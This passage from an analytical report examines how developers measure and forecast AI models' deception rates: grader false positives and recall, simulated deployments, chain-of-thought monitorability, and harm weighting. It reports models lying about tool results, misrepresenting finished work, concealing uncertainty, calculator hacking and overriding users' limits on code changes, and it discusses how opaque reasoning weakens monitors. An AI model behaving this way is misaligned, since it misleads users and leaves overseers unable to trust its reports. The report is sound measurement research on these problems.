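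Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

OpenAI doesn't give the monitor's false-positive rate. The table shows what three possible values would mean for the 2.1% in production and for GPT-5 Thinking's 17% on the coding test, holding recall at 84%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same monitor graded that test, so the last column is only illustrative.

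| False-positive rate | True rate if 2.1% flagged | Precision if 2.1% flagged | True rate if 17% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2.0% | 81% | 20% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 53% | 19% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 5% | 18% |

Grader error affects the production rate far more than the test rate. From the first row to the last, the production estimate falls from 2.0% to almost nothing, while the test estimate falls by about a tenth. If the monitor keeps its 81% precision in traffic, as the first row assumes, its false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out, and the published 2.1% would be almost exactly right.

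An imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show. The two errors balance when the true rate equals:

false-positive rate ÷ (false-positive rate + 1 − recall)

If a grader has a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 1%, its measured deception rate matches the true rate only when the true rate is 5.9%. The measured rate would be 2.1% for a true production rate of 1.3%, and 17% for a true test rate of 19%.

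False alarms therefore make the gap look smaller than it is. The published coding and production rates differ by a factor of 8, but the corrected rates would differ by a factor of about 10 with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and nearly 15 with a rate of 1%. Missed deception could make the gap look larger than it is if the grader missed a larger share of it in real conversations than in the test. But even with no false alarms, the grader would have to miss about 88% of the deceptive answers in production to explain the whole gap.

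### What the internal dataset implies

The GPT-5 card doesn't say what share of the internal dataset was deceptive. Without that number, precision and recall don't determine the false-positive rate.

If 500 of 1,000 conversations were deceptive, the monitor caught 420 of them. Those 420 made up 81% of its flags, so it must also have flagged about 99 of the 500 honest conversations, a false-positive rate of about 20%. The rate can't be that high in real traffic, where the monitor flagged 2.1% of all answers. If it had flagged 20% of the honest answers there, it would have flagged about 20% of all answers or more.

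The same calculation for other datasets gives:

| Deceptive share of the dataset | Implied false-positive rate | True production rate if it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | Impossible |
| 50% | 20% | Impossible |

Either less than about 10% of the dataset was deceptive, or the monitor made fewer mistakes on ordinary honest answers than on the honest answers in the dataset. The second explanation is easy to believe. Lee and colleagues point out that developers build such datasets to study graders' mistakes, which is a reason to include honest conversations that look suspicious, such as one where the model admits that a tool failed. Most real conversations, such as a request to correct spelling, are easier to judge.

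In OpenAI's 2024 count for o1-preview, only about half of the 811 flagged answers clearly fit the later definition of deception, so the grader's precision under that definition was about 50%. The other half gave it a false-positive rate of just 0.4%. A grader can therefore have a very low false-positive rate even when about half of its flags are wrong. This is only a rough check, and the figures may not apply to GPT-5, because OpenAI used a different grader with a broader definition on synthetic prompts.

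GPT-5.2's production rate of 1.6% also limits how high the false-positive rate could have been. If OpenAI used an equally accurate monitor for that model, the false-positive rate can't have been above 1.6%, and GPT-5 Thinking's true rate must have been at least 0.6%. If the monitor's recall was also as high in traffic as in tests, a true rate near 2% seems more plausible than one near zero.

Recall can vary a good deal with the kind of case. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports tests of a later monitor, which checks coding agents for misbehaviour and rates its severity from 0 to 4. The monitor's recall was 100% and 99.1% on two test datasets, and 97.6% on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled severity 3. At the same threshold, recall was 69% on 63 transcripts that OpenAI considered borderline for severity 3.

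OpenAI also removed individual categories from the monitor's instructions to see how it would handle misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at level 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3. Human reviewers mainly look at levels 3 and 4.

If recall for GPT-5 Thinking's deception were 69% in traffic instead of 84%, and the false-positive rate were 0.4%, the true production rate would be 2.5% instead of 2.0%. Assuming a false-positive rate of 2% changes the estimate much more.

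These calculations also assume that the dataset's labels are correct. OpenAI's separate grader for factual errors agreed with human judgments 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. Labels for deception may be similarly uncertain, since someone has to decide whether a model knew that it was overstating its confidence.

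### Correcting a rate for grader error

The rearranged formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test, and several recent papers apply it to language-model graders.

Correcting a measured rate for the classifier's errors can change it very little when the thing being counted is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that a classifier found security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. On a validation set of 200 skills, the classifier correctly flagged 52 of 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 safe ones. The corrected rate was 26.5%.

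That classifier had 87% precision and 83% recall on its validation set, close to the figures for OpenAI's monitor. But if only 2% of skills were vulnerable, it would flag about 7% of all skills, and fewer than a quarter of those flags would be correct.

Correcting a low rate takes many labelled examples. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a grader flags 30% of answers, and about 200 labelled examples are enough to estimate the true rate to within an interval 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide would be useless for a production rate of 2.1%. Most of the difficulty is in measuring the false-positive rate. A grader that makes no mistakes on 100 honest answers could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, which is enough to account for every flag in GPT-5 Thinking's production sample. With no mistakes on 1,000 honest answers, the limit would be about 0.3%.

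Lee and colleagues also derive a formula for dividing a fixed labelling budget between honest and deceptive answers. For a flagged share of 2.1%, a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it gives roughly seven honest answers for every deceptive one. For a test with 17% flagged, it gives about three honest answers for every four deceptive ones. A dataset that suits a constructed test may therefore contain too few honest answers to validate a deception rate in production.

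Comparing two rates is harder still, because each rate has its own uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses 48 calibration examples per condition to correct the difference between two experimental conditions, and gets an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. That would be too wide to detect even the 14.9-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking's coding and production rates.

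Low recall causes a different problem because the classifier misses cases and can report too low a rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions in real use, a model grader caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. At that recall, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29 to 56%. The paper gives this range only as an illustration, because it measured recall per pattern and the formula requires recall per answer. It concludes more firmly that a near-zero rate from such a grader is weak evidence that defects are rare.

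If OpenAI's monitor caught only a fifth of deceptive answers in traffic and raised no false alarms, GPT-5 Thinking's true production rate would be 10.5%. That is close to its rates on the broken-browser and missing-chart tests, so most of the gap would disappear. Recall seems unlikely to fall that far from the 84% measured on the internal dataset, but the card doesn't report recall in traffic.

### When the grader's errors differ between samples

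Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when deception is much rarer in traffic than in the labelled dataset, provided the grader's false-positive and false-negative rates are the same in both. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and it wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The paper also corrected the results for pairs of human-written comments, although the calibration set contained no such pairs. It calls the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested".

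Removing personal details from ChatGPT traffic may cause extra grading errors. OpenAI suspects that it inflated GPT-5.5's count of fabricated facts in simulation, and it could mislead the grader in live traffic too. For example, a user might give a date of birth, which the model repeats correctly. If the software deleted the date from the user's message but missed it in the answer, the date would appear to have no source, and the grader might label it a fabrication.

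OpenAI doesn't say whether this happens. If it led the grader to flag one honest answer in 1,000, it would add about 100 flags per 100,000 answers, almost a third of the rate for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4's live traffic. A constructed test contains no real personal details to remove, so validating a grader on test answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

Fabricated facts are hard to grade for other reasons as well. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that its grader for this category is "known to have lower precision", but doesn't say how low. If half of GPT-5.4's flags for fabricated facts were false alarms, the total rate across its eight deception categories would fall from about 1,131 to 969 per 100,000.

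The rarest categories leave even less room for error. Graders flagged 8.3 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers for false claims of background work. Even if every flag were wrong, the graders would have misflagged only about one honest answer in 12,000, which is an excellent false-positive rate. OpenAI warns that its labels may be less precise for rare behaviour.

The same graders can also give different rates for live and simulated answers from one model. For GPT-5.5, the median multiplicative error (the larger rate divided by the smaller) was 1.5x across the categories of misaligned behaviour, and chance couldn't explain several of the differences. For disallowed content, the median was 1.2x. The model may have behaved differently in the simulation, as GPT-5.4 did with calculator hacking, or the graders may have made different mistakes on the two samples. OpenAI would need hand-labelled answers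 from both samples to tell which explanation is right.

A grader's errors can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler found that using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores can make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence.

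OpenAI's monitor would have a J above 0.8 if its recall were as high in traffic as in tests, so this problem should be much less severe. But small differences in false-positive rates still matter when deception is rare. If two models both deceive 1% of the time, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of one model's honest answers and 1% of the other's, their measured rates would be 1.3% and 1.8%, making the second model look nearly 40% more deceptive.

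If the monitor's error rates were the same for o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the published figures understate GPT-5 Thinking's improvement. With a correction for a 1% false-positive rate, o3's true deception rate in production would be about 3.5 times GPT-5 Thinking's, instead of 2.3 times. The improvement in production would then be larger than the one on the coding test, whereas the published rates show a smaller one.

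### Grading without the chain of thought

Williams and colleagues measured how much less accurate a grader is without the model's chain of thought. They graded answers that three GPT-5-series models had written for WildChat conversations, with and without the chain of thought, and compared both sets of rates with rates from live traffic. For misaligned behaviour, which is mostly deception, the average error was 2.5x with the chain of thought and 3.1x without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

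This is weak evidence that graders can manage without the reasoning. WildChat's conversations are several years old and don't match current use, which adds error to both sets of rates and makes any effect of the reasoning harder to detect. Mistakes about individual answers can also cancel out in the overall rates. A grader that missed 50 deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 50 honest ones would still report the right rate. The live rates also came from graders that did read the reasoning, so they aren't an independent measure of how often the answers were deceptive.

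Results for single categories are more informative. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the comparison on five models, adding o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Without the chain of thought, the average error rose only from 3.6x to 4.0x, but the error for concealed uncertainty, which often shows only in the reasoning, roughly tripled. The graders could still see the model's tool calls, so they could check whether a model that claimed to have run a search had done so.

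Concealed uncertainty made up more than a fifth of the deception flags in GPT-5.4's live traffic. An outside group without access to the model's reasoning could therefore measure false claims about tools fairly well and still get a large part of the total wrong.

Even with full access, a grader's recall depends on how openly a model writes about what it is doing. In a test of whether coding agents mishandle users' files, OpenAI found that a monitor reading only the models' reasoning did much better on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-5.5. Sol described its planned deletions and changes more explicitly. OpenAI says this shows that Sol's behaviour was easier to observe, not necessarily worse.

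Less readable reasoning could likewise lower a model's measured deception rate without making it more honest. This concern has grown since OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. For example, two models might each deceive in 3% of their answers, while a grader catches 84% of the deceptive answers from one and 60% from the other, whose reasoning is less readable. If the grader also wrongly flags 0.4% of honest answers, it would flag 2.9% of the first model's answers and 2.2% of the second's, and the second model would appear about a quarter less deceptive.

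## Which figure better forecasts behaviour after release

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before it has any live traffic. To estimate how often the model will misbehave in use, the developer can run constructed tests, simulate deployment, or assume that the model will behave like the previous one. Williams and colleagues compared these three approaches. Simulation gave better forecasts than their constructed test, although the evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Overall, simulation did no better than assuming the new model would behave like the previous one. The constructed test covered only disallowed content, so the study doesn't show how well honesty tests forecast deception.

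### The forecasting study

The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content or poor handling of sensitive conversations, eight were the kinds of deception listed earlier, and one was the model stating in its reasoning that it was being tested. The live rates came from about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues simulated the deployments after the fact.

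On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released, they preregistered their forecasts for it by putting the forecasts and the scoring rules in a public registry. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the live rates until the next day. The team therefore made the main forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but GPT-5.4 had by then been in use for about six weeks, and they could have formed some impression of how it behaved.

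The revision didn't improve every forecast. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI estimated before release that about 47 of every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy. The revised forecast was 36.5, and the rate after release was 63.4.

The constructed test was Challenging Prompts, the set of real prompts on which earlier models had failed. Its failure rates are far higher than production rates, so Williams and colleagues had to convert them. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models:

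log(production rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's test result into the equation. This means estimating two unknowns, α and β, from only three data points.

### Forecasting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Nine categories of disallowed content appear in both the simulation and Challenging Prompts, and the four models give three changes in each category, or 27 in all. The last row of this table covers only the nine changes to GPT-5.4:

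| Changes | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Production rate changed by at least 1.5x | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Production rate changed by less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

The simulation was better only at forecasting large changes. For small ones, neither method did much better than chance, which is unsurprising, since many of those changes could be noise.

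Three of the test set's six errors on large changes were for extremism. None of the four models failed any extremism prompt, so every comparison was a tie, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. That seems fair, because the test showed no change when the live rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. But the simulated rates were only about 1 per 100,000, so the simulation's correct forecasts probably depended on a few flagged answers. Without extremism, the simulation correctly forecast 9 of 10 large changes and the test set 7. The two methods disagreed on only two of these, both for violent wrongdoing, which is too few to show that one is better.

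Both methods also did equally well overall on the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the only ones that Williams and colleagues forecast without knowing the outcome. The simulation correctly predicted all four large changes, while the test set correctly predicted two of them but did better on the small changes.

A test score can also overstate how badly a model will behave after release. GPT-5.5 failed on 13.2% of the hate prompts, up from 5.7% for GPT-5.4, which would suggest a large increase in such failures in production. OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations.

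### Forecasting the rate itself

Forecasting a rate is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5x for the simulation. Forecast and live rates were also strongly correlated across the three releases (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

Repeating GPT-5.2's live rates as a forecast for GPT-5.4 does about as well as the simulation. The median error is also about 1.5x, and the correlation with GPT-5.4's live rates is 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation. Behaviour that was rare in one model is usually rare in the next, so the older rates capture much of the variation in GPT-5.4's rates, which range from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000.

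For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the live result. If the forecast rate is p and graders flag K of N answers, the score is:

−(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) ÷ N

A lower score is better. A twofold error raises the score much more in a common category than in a rare one, so a few common categories can determine the result.

They then calculated a p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good. They did so for each version of the forecasts:

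| Forecasts | Simulation against no change | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The final p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the two methods were equally good, each category's score difference would be equally likely to favour either one. The differences in nine categories have 512 possible combinations of signs, and 24 of these favour the simulation at least as strongly as the actual result did (24 ÷ 512 = 0.047). If two more combinations had done so, the p-value would have been above 0.05.

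Williams and colleagues say that this result should not count as confirmatory. A p-value threshold of 0.05 limits false positives to 5% only if researchers choose their analysis before they see the outcomes. After seeing GPT-5.4's live rates, they discovered a mistake in how they had converted the test results. Correcting it improved the test set's forecasts and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047.

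They also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Both corrections counted against their method, so there is little reason to suspect they were looking for a favourable result. But a reader can't know which other mistakes they would have noticed if the outcomes had been different. The only forecasts they made before release didn't significantly beat either alternative.

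The method of conversion also explains part of the test set's poor showing. Three categories account for about 97% of the simulation's advantage:

| Category | GPT-5.4 live | Simulation | Converted test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

These rates are per 100,000 answers. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test, so the fitted line predicted a rate close to zero. For sexual content, the earlier models with higher failure rates on the test happened to have lower rates in production, so the line predicted a lower production rate for GPT-5.4 because its test result was worse. A conversion in which worse test results always meant more failures in production might have done better, although it would have required disregarding the production data for sexual content.

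The simplest method was to repeat the production rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, for these nine categories of disallowed content. On the published scores, this also forecast the new model's rates better than its converted results on a constructed test did, and almost as well as the simulation.

A forecast of no change can never warn a developer about a new problem. Williams and colleagues argue that large changes matter most, and the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5x, but in only 3 of the other 9. Looking only at the 11 favours the simulation somewhat, because a no-change forecast must be wrong by at least 1.5x in each of them. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much, but still needs some way to detect them, which the previous model's rates can't provide.

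### Forecasts for each kind of deception

For deception, the only comparison is between the simulation and the assumption of no change. The rates are again per 100,000 answers:

| Type | GPT-5.2 live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 live | Error of forecast | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying About Tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04x | 3.2x |
| Misrepresenting Work Completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.09x | 1.01x |
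| Confirmation Hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3x | 2.6x |
| Conceals Uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4x | 1.01x |
| Claims Background Work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5x | 1.9x |
| Claims Real-World Experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2x | 1.4x |
| Fabricated Facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5x | 1.2x |
| Calculator Hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21x | 3.2x |
| Sum | 953.7 | 997.4 | 1,130.6 | 1.13x | 1.19x |

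The best evidence for simulation is its forecast of lying about tools. The live rate more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of it. A developer that saw this forecast before release would have known that the new model was prone to misreporting what its tools returned, and roughly how often it would do so.

For fabricated facts, by contrast, the simulation forecast that the rate would fall by about half, but it rose by a fifth. This was the most common kind of deception in GPT-5.4's live traffic, so the scoring rule penalised the error heavily. The simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast if only the other 19 categories had been scored. It would also have finished slightly ahead if it had forecast calculator hacking correctly. Williams and colleagues attribute that error mainly to a flaw in the simulated environment. The p-value of 0.66 therefore reflects these two large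 errors more than a general failure.

The simulation's estimate of the overall deception rate was more accurate than most of its estimates for individual kinds of deception. It was 12% too low, because the simulation produced too few fabricated facts but too much concealed uncertainty, and these errors partly cancelled out. The overall estimate was still good, but someone using the simulation to decide which kind of deception to fix first would have chosen concealed uncertainty, when fabricated facts were more common.

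Simulation can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has written a test for. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of answers, or 20 in the sample of 700,000. An automated search of the live conversations found none. The threshold assumes that the search would detect any new behaviour that occurred at least 10 times. The main evidence for this is that the same kind of search on simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

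### Do honesty tests forecast deception?

None of these results compares a constructed honesty test with deception in production. Challenging Prompts has no deception categories, and the baseline safety evaluations in the GPT-5.4 card report deception only from simulated conversations. Challenging Prompts forecast poorly, which is a reason for caution about honesty tests, but most of these tests target types of obstacle rather than individual past failures.

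The four models with both kinds of deception rate allow a rough check. There are three changes from one model to the next and three tests with results throughout, which gives nine forecasts of direction. Six were right:

| Change | Production rate | Coding Deception | Browsing Broken Tools | Missing charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | Fell | Right | Right | Right |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Rose | Right | Wrong | Right |
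| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Fell | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Two of the six correct forecasts came from changes of less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The rise on missing charts from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 may come partly from a change in grading. The tests clearly agreed with production only from o3 to GPT-5, when every rate fell by more than half. This gives little reason to rely on honesty tests to forecast the direction of smaller changes, though the results cover too few models to show that the tests are useless as forecasts.

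*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests deception by AI agents in 28 professional scenarios, gives another reason for caution. Each scenario is run both under neutral conditions and with an added inducement to deceive. Inducements increased deception in all nine leading models tested. Some models with low rates under neutral conditions became much more deceptive when induced, so which of two models ranked as more honest could depend on the condition.

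Both conditions are constructed, so the benchmark doesn't show which ranking would match ordinary use. But if two tests can rank the same models differently on honesty, at least one of them must be a poor guide to their ranking in ordinary use. With inducements, deception was more common in medical, legal and financial scenarios than in software tasks where the agent could run checks on its work. A coding test may therefore be of little use for predicting how a model will behave when a user asks about a contract.

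### Sycophancy and factual errors

The GPT-5 card pairs constructed tests with more representative measurements for two other behaviours. One is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. The other is factual error. This table adds deception for comparison:

| Behaviour | Models | Fall on constructed tests | Fall in representative conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
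| Sycophancy | GPT-4o to GPT-5 main | 64% | 69% for free users, 75% for paid users |
| Factual error | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking | 13% on SimpleQA, over 80% on LongFact and FActScore | 65% |
| Factual error | GPT-4o to GPT-5 main | 10% on SimpleQA | 26% |
| Deception | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking | 64% to 90% | 56% |

The sycophancy test forecast the improvement well. OpenAI gave the models a fixed set of messages that could draw a sycophantic answer, and the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5 main, the fast model in the GPT-5 family. Sycophancy then fell by 69 to 75% in early A/B tests with real users.

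The test messages resembled production traffic, which may be why the two results were so close. OpenAI had also trained the model against sycophancy on production-like conversations, so the training setting was roughly the same as the one where it later measured the problem. The comparison isn't exact, because the test score measures how sycophantic the answers were and the live figure measures how often sycophancy occurred.

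SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, gave a much worse forecast. Without web access, GPT-5 Thinking answered 40% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 46% for o3. Much of that improvement came from declining to answer about 5% of the questions, since accuracy rose by only one point. But when OpenAI checked answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5 Thinking's share of incorrect factual claims was 65% lower than o3's, and 78% fewer of its answers contained a major error.

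The difference in web access can't fully explain this. Even without browsing, GPT-5 Thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on LongFact and FActScore, whose prompts call for long answers about people, objects and concepts. A user who asks ChatGPT to explain something usually wants an answer with many claims, and a model can leave uncertain claims out of such an answer. Each SimpleQA question calls for a single fact, so a model that can't recall it has to guess or decline.

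SimpleQA understated the improvement in real use, and the other two tests overstated it. All three showed the right direction, but this was easy to forecast because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to reduce each of these behaviours, and almost every measure improved. The direction would be harder to forecast for a change like the one from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, where deception fell in production but rose on some tests.

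### Forecasts from old public conversations

Simulation needs real conversations, which outside researchers usually don't have. WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, can be used to test how closely the conversations in a simulation have to match current use. When Williams and colleagues used it to estimate live rates, the average error was 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for simulations that used OpenAI's recent data, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.00014).

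An error of 2.44x is small for a forecast based on conversations two or three years old. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. In 63.9% of comparisons between two GPT-5-series models on a given category, the WildChat results correctly predicted which would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll studied five models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Because the rates covered four orders of magnitude, the estimates were precise enough to distinguish common behaviour from rare behaviour, but not to detect most changes between successive models. The estimates could still reveal some faults specific to one model. For example, GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often in WildChat conversations as in live traffic.

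Forecasts from WildChat were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to AI agents. They report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6x they give for all misaligned behaviour, so it probably comes from a different kind of average, which one or two extreme errors could dominate. The forecasts for these six categories were also significantly worse on their formal score.

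The six, which include fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, misrepresented work and lying about tools, made up 95% of the deception flags in GPT-5.4's live traffic. WildChat is therefore a better substitute for private data for studying disallowed content than for studying deception. Its users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly in short conversations, so a new model that continues those conversations has few chances to misreport a search or falsely claim to have finished a long task.

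### Agreement with Petri's constructed audits

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. They gave the models 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each answer contained anything misaligned. They let the judge decide what counted as misaligned because companies have different rules about acceptable content.

Eleven of these models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing software. Some points in those results had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred which models they were from release dates. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.97, with 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

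This is the strongest evidence so far that a constructed test can rank models in the same order as representative conversations do. The match is surprising because Petri uses long, invented scenarios to look for serious misbehaviour, while many of the WildChat prompts are brief and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right.

WildChat results may reflect a general tendency to behave safely that also applies when the stakes are high. If so, ordinary conversations would help forecast dangerous behaviour that rarely appears in them. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common failures, such as following instructions too readily, handling uncertainty badly or making things up. The two methods would then agree because both measure the general quality of a model's answers, and their agreement would be weak evidence about serious misbehaviour.

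The models' ages might also explain part of the match. Sheahan and Carroll found that scores improved over time in a similar way on both measures. If newer models generally do better, any two reasonable measures will produce similar rankings of models released over a long period. Ranking two models released a few months apart is harder, but closer to what a developer needs when deciding whether to replace one with the other.

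The comparison also covers all kinds of misaligned behaviour, so it can't show that an honesty test would rank models correctly on deception. A ranking also doesn't show how often each model misbehaves. One model could misbehave twice as often as another in audits and ten times as often in ordinary conversations, and their order would be the same on both measures.

Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models because they follow similar policies. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The match with Petri is better evidence against strong favouritism, since a judge that consistently favoured OpenAI's models would probably have ordered more than two pairs differently from Anthropic's audits.

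## From how often a model deceives to how much harm it does

A developer that can forecast how often a model will deceive users still doesn't know how much harm the deception will do. Many users will ignore a deceptive answer or lose a few seconds to it, while a few may lose a week's work. A simple estimate multiplies four things:

expected harm = number of answers × production rate × chance that the user relies on the answer × damage if the user does

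Developers can estimate how often a model deceives users in production by counting deceptive answers in a sample of their own records. But published deception rates, whether from honesty tests or real conversations, don't measure whether users rely on those answers or how much damage results. A user relies on a deceptive answer by acting as though its false part were true, for example by releasing a program because the model claimed to have tested it.

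A constructed honesty test doesn't estimate any of the four terms for users as a whole, but the deception rate it measures is useful to people who are often in the situation it recreates.

### How a rare kind of deception can do most of the harm

Reliance and damage vary between kinds of deception, so it makes sense to estimate the harm from each kind separately and add up the results. This illustration uses invented figures for two kinds of deception in one million answers:

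| | Leaves out a required citation | Falsely claims that a backup succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Production rate | 1% | 0.002% |
| Deceptive answers | 10,000 | 20 |
| Chance that the user relies on the answer | 10% | 50% |
| Time lost if the user does | 1 minute | 10 hours |
| Expected loss | 17 hours | 100 hours |

The false backup claims are 500 times rarer than the missing citations but do six times as much harm in total. If the developer eliminated the missing citations, the overall deception rate would fall by 99.8% but the harm would fall by only 14%. If the false backup claims doubled, the overall rate would rise from 1.002% to 1.004%, an increase too small to notice, but the harm would rise by 86%.

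Multiplying the average chance that users rely on an answer by their average loss can also mislead, because people may check an answer more carefully when more depends on it. Suppose half the users would lose 1 hour and rely on the answer 80% of the time, while the other half would lose 19 hours and rely on it 20% of the time. Multiplying the averages, 50% and 10 hours, gives an expected loss of 5 hours per deceptive answer, but the true figure is 2.3 hours.

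### Minor and serious deception in the published rates

The overall production rates give every deceptive answer the same weight, whether minor or serious. OpenAI found GPT-5 Thinking worse than o3 in only one category, leaving out required sources, which seems fairly minor. Often there was nothing relevant to cite, so many of those omissions probably did users very little harm.

Giving the missing citations less weight would make GPT-5 Thinking's improvement over o3 larger than the published factor of 2.3, because every other category improved. But some of the answers may have had relevant sources to cite, and leaving them out makes those answers harder for users to check.

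Weighting deceptive answers by harm could also change the comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The sum of the deception categories was 19% higher for GPT-5.4, mostly because it lied about tools more often. If each lie about a tool does five times as much harm as any other deceptive answer, expected harm per answer was about 61% higher. If it does a tenth as much, expected harm was about 6% higher. Both calculations assume that users rely equally on every kind of deceptive answer.

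A production rate also counts an answer once, however many false claims it contains, so it can change much less than the share of claims that are false. For example, in conversations where users had reported factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer, which gave it more chances to get at least one wrong.

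### A severity scale for coding work

For the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 redo the final part of its employees' past coding tasks, and a monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 misbehaviour occurred at a rate of 0.01% for both models, and severity 4 never occurred. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but nearly all of this misbehaviour was low severity.

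These ratings cover misaligned behaviour in general. Behaviours that became more common in GPT-5.5 included ignoring a user's limits on what code it could change and starting work when the user had only asked a question. A model can do either and still report its actions accurately. OpenAI cautions that the results are more useful as evidence about risk inside the company than as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

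Even for employees, a rate of 0.01% is hard to interpret without knowing how much worse each severity level is than the one below. If each level does ten times as much harm, severity 3 at a rate of 0.01% does as much harm as severity 1 at 1%. If each level does only twice as much, the equivalent rate for severity 1 is 0.04%.

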